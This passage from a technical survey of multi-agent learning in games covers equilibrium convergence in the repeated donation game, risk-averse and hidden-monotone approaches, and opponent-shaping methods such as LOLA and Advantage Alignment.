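All the entries are positive, so all three strategies are strict and the local theorems apply, provided that every state occurs. Tit-for-tat fails because it is not subgame perfect. Generous tit-for-tat leaves the other player indifferent between its actions, so learners that move away from it have no incentive to return.

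The coverage condition is harder to meet. The theorem assumes that every state occurs with positive probability under every policy. Two always-defect players reach mutual cooperation only by mistake. With an error rate of 1%, this happens in about one match in 1,000, so the players are slow to learn what to do after it.

The local theorems also do not determine which equilibrium the learners approach. If both players cooperate with probability p in the opening round and after mutual cooperation, and defect otherwise, gradient ascent leads them to grim trigger when p starts above 0.61 and to always-defect when it starts below. Both equilibria have a local guarantee, but grim trigger is worth 20 and always-defect is worth 0.

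Chen and Li (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Gradient for Nash Equilibria Learning of General-sum Stochastic Games*, assume a global condition weaker than monotonicity: there is some joint strategy z\* that the players' combined gradients never point away from, whatever the players' current strategies. Their method uses extragradient steps, and a weighted average of each player's possible gain from changing strategy goes to zero. The repeated donation game violates this condition because it has three strict equilibria. At each one, the gradients point away from every other joint strategy, so z\* would have to equal all three at once.

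### A target that is easier to reach

Another approach is to stop aiming for Nash equilibria, commonly by adding an entropy penalty, which can turn a difficult game into a monotone one. However, the penalty needed depends on the payoffs, which the players may not know in advance. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) removes this dependence by also making players risk-averse.

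Each player evaluates its strategy as if an imaginary adversary could shift the opponent's probabilities but were penalized for doing so. The game then has four players, two real and two imaginary. A player's payoff matrix appears only in the zero-sum game against its own adversary, so it cancels out of the monotonicity inequality, as in any zero-sum matrix game. Only the penalty links the two real players, and it contains no payoffs.

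Suppose the adversary's penalty is 1/(2τ) times the squared distance by which it shifts the opponent's strategy, and each player's penalty is ε/2 times the squared length of its own strategy vector. The four-player game is then monotone exactly when ετ is at least 1/4, whatever the payoffs. Above 1/4 it is strongly monotone, so extragradient shrinks the error by a constant factor per step.

The drawback is bias, because a strongly monotone game has a single equilibrium, and if the game is symmetric, both players must behave alike in it. In chicken, with ε = τ = 1, each driver stops with probability 12/13 and earns about 0.04 a round. The two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other stops no longer exist. This bias may be acceptable for modelling people, since Mazumdar and colleagues found that parameters in the tractable range reproduce people's average play in 13 experimental games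 to within 1%.

Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, extend the idea to discounted Markov games. Their Q-learning method treats the long-run values in each state as a payoff matrix, computes the matrix's risk-averse equilibrium and uses it to update the values. Errors shrink at every update if the discount factor is below a threshold that depends on how strongly monotone the modified game is. The threshold is needed because errors in the values also move the equilibrium. When each player has two actions, a payoff error of 0.01 moves the strategies by at most 0.057/α, where α measures strong monotonicity.

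When this convergence guarantee applies to a repeated game, the players learn to repeat the one-shot risk-averse equilibrium after every history. If they all play this way, their current actions don't affect the future, so nobody has a reason to change, and this is an equilibrium of the modified repeated game. If updates shrink every error, there can be only one stationary equilibrium, so it must be this one. The players therefore cannot converge to strategies such as grim trigger. In the donation game with ε = τ = 1, they would defect in every round.

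### Changing variables

Some games are not monotone in the variables the players adjust, but become monotone after a change of variables. Researchers call these games hidden monotone. For example, the game with payoff xy is monotone in x and y. If the minimiser instead adjusts θ and the maximiser adjusts φ, with x = θ³ and y = φ³, the game is not monotone in θ and φ, because the minimiser's cost θ³φ³ is concave in θ wherever θ and φ have opposite signs.

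Occupancy measures, which record how often each state and action occur, are the natural change of variables for repeated games. A player's payoff against grim trigger is far from linear in its probability of cooperating, but it is linear in the occupancy measure. This makes one player's problem convex while the opponent's strategy stays fixed. When both players learn, the occupancy measures available to each depend on the other's strategy, so the constraints on the new variables no longer separate by player.

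If all four states occur, no continuous, invertible change of each player's variables can make the repeated donation game monotone. The equilibria of a monotone game form a convex set, which is connected, and such a change of variables would keep it connected. But the repeated donation game has at least three strict equilibria, which are isolated points, so its set of equilibria is not connected.

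Rates do exist for two classes of games with hidden structure. Both concern convex Markov games, where a player's objective is a concave function of its occupancy measure instead of a sum of rewards. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) gives policy gradient methods that reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, even though each player has only an inexact estimate of its own gradient. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) covers a wider class in which the objectives share a potential. Reaching an error of ε takes

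- 1/ε² iterations with exact gradients,
- 1/ε⁴ samples with a simulator that can start from any state, and
- 1/ε⁵ samples from ordinary play.

For ε = 0.01, these are 10,000, 100 million and 10 billion, ignoring constants. The donation game is not zero-sum and has no potential. An approximate potential would not help much either, because the four single-player changes that added up to −36 imply that an α-potential needs an α of at least 9, almost half the payoff from mutual cooperation.

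### Anticipating the other learner

Opponent shaping drops the assumption that the rest of the world stands still. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018 with LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. A LOLA learner adds a second term to its own gradient, which is the product of three quantities:

- the size of the opponent's learning step,
- the effect of a change in the opponent's strategy on the learner's payoff, and
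- the effect of the learner's strategy on the opponent's gradient.

In the donation game, a learner that makes its cooperation more conditional gives the opponent a reason to cooperate, which benefits the learner later. In the earlier example, both players cooperate with probability p in the opening round and after mutual cooperation, and their other cooperation probabilities stay at zero. If both use the LOLA gradient with a step of 0.1, p rises from any starting point above about 0.38, instead of 0.61. Shaping therefore lets the learners reach cooperation from more starting points, though they still defect if they start below the new threshold.

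A learner needs the opponent's payoff function, current strategy and learning rule to compute the third quantity. LOLA is therefore not uncoupled, so Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem does not apply to it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) also criticizes LOLA for relying on higher-order derivatives, whose estimates are very noisy, and for accounting for only the opponent's next update.

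Liu and colleagues point out that most shaping algorithms have no guarantee of convergence or of the quality of the outcome. They name one exception, Stable Opponent Shaping (2019), by Alistair Letcher and colleagues, which provably converges if the opponent is a naive learner who takes one gradient step on the latest loss. This guarantee does not cover an opponent who also shapes. Later variants, including COLA and POLA in 2022, refine the LOLA update.

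Model-Free Opponent Shaping (2022) does not need the opponent's parameters. A meta-learner observes how its own behaviour changes the opponent over a long stretch of learning, then adjusts that behaviour. This captures long-term effects, but each trial must run for the whole stretch.

Advantage Alignment (2025), by Duque and colleagues, is cheaper. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes how it replaces a player's advantage for an action, meaning how much better the action is than average, with

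own advantage + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (other player's advantage).

The constant β sets the strength of shaping, and with several opponents the formula adds one such term for each. The rule resembles tit-for-tat. Suppose β = 1 and an action lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If the player's last two advantages were both +1, the discounted sum is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and the action scores −1 + 0.9 × 1.71 × 3 = 3.6. If they were both −1, it scores −5.6. The method handles more than two players and large state spaces, but it needs estimates of the other players' advantages, which requires information about their payoffs.

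Researchers have also begun to search for shaping rules instead of designing them by hand, as in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026). *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) is the work most directly linked to the local rates. The guarantees of Giannou and colleagues hold only once learners are inside an equilibrium's region of attraction, and this paper studies whether shaping makes learners more likely to enter a chosen region in finite time. Its main tests are the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which are small enough for researchers to map the regions directly. A rate for the whole process would have to bound the time before entry as well as the time after it.
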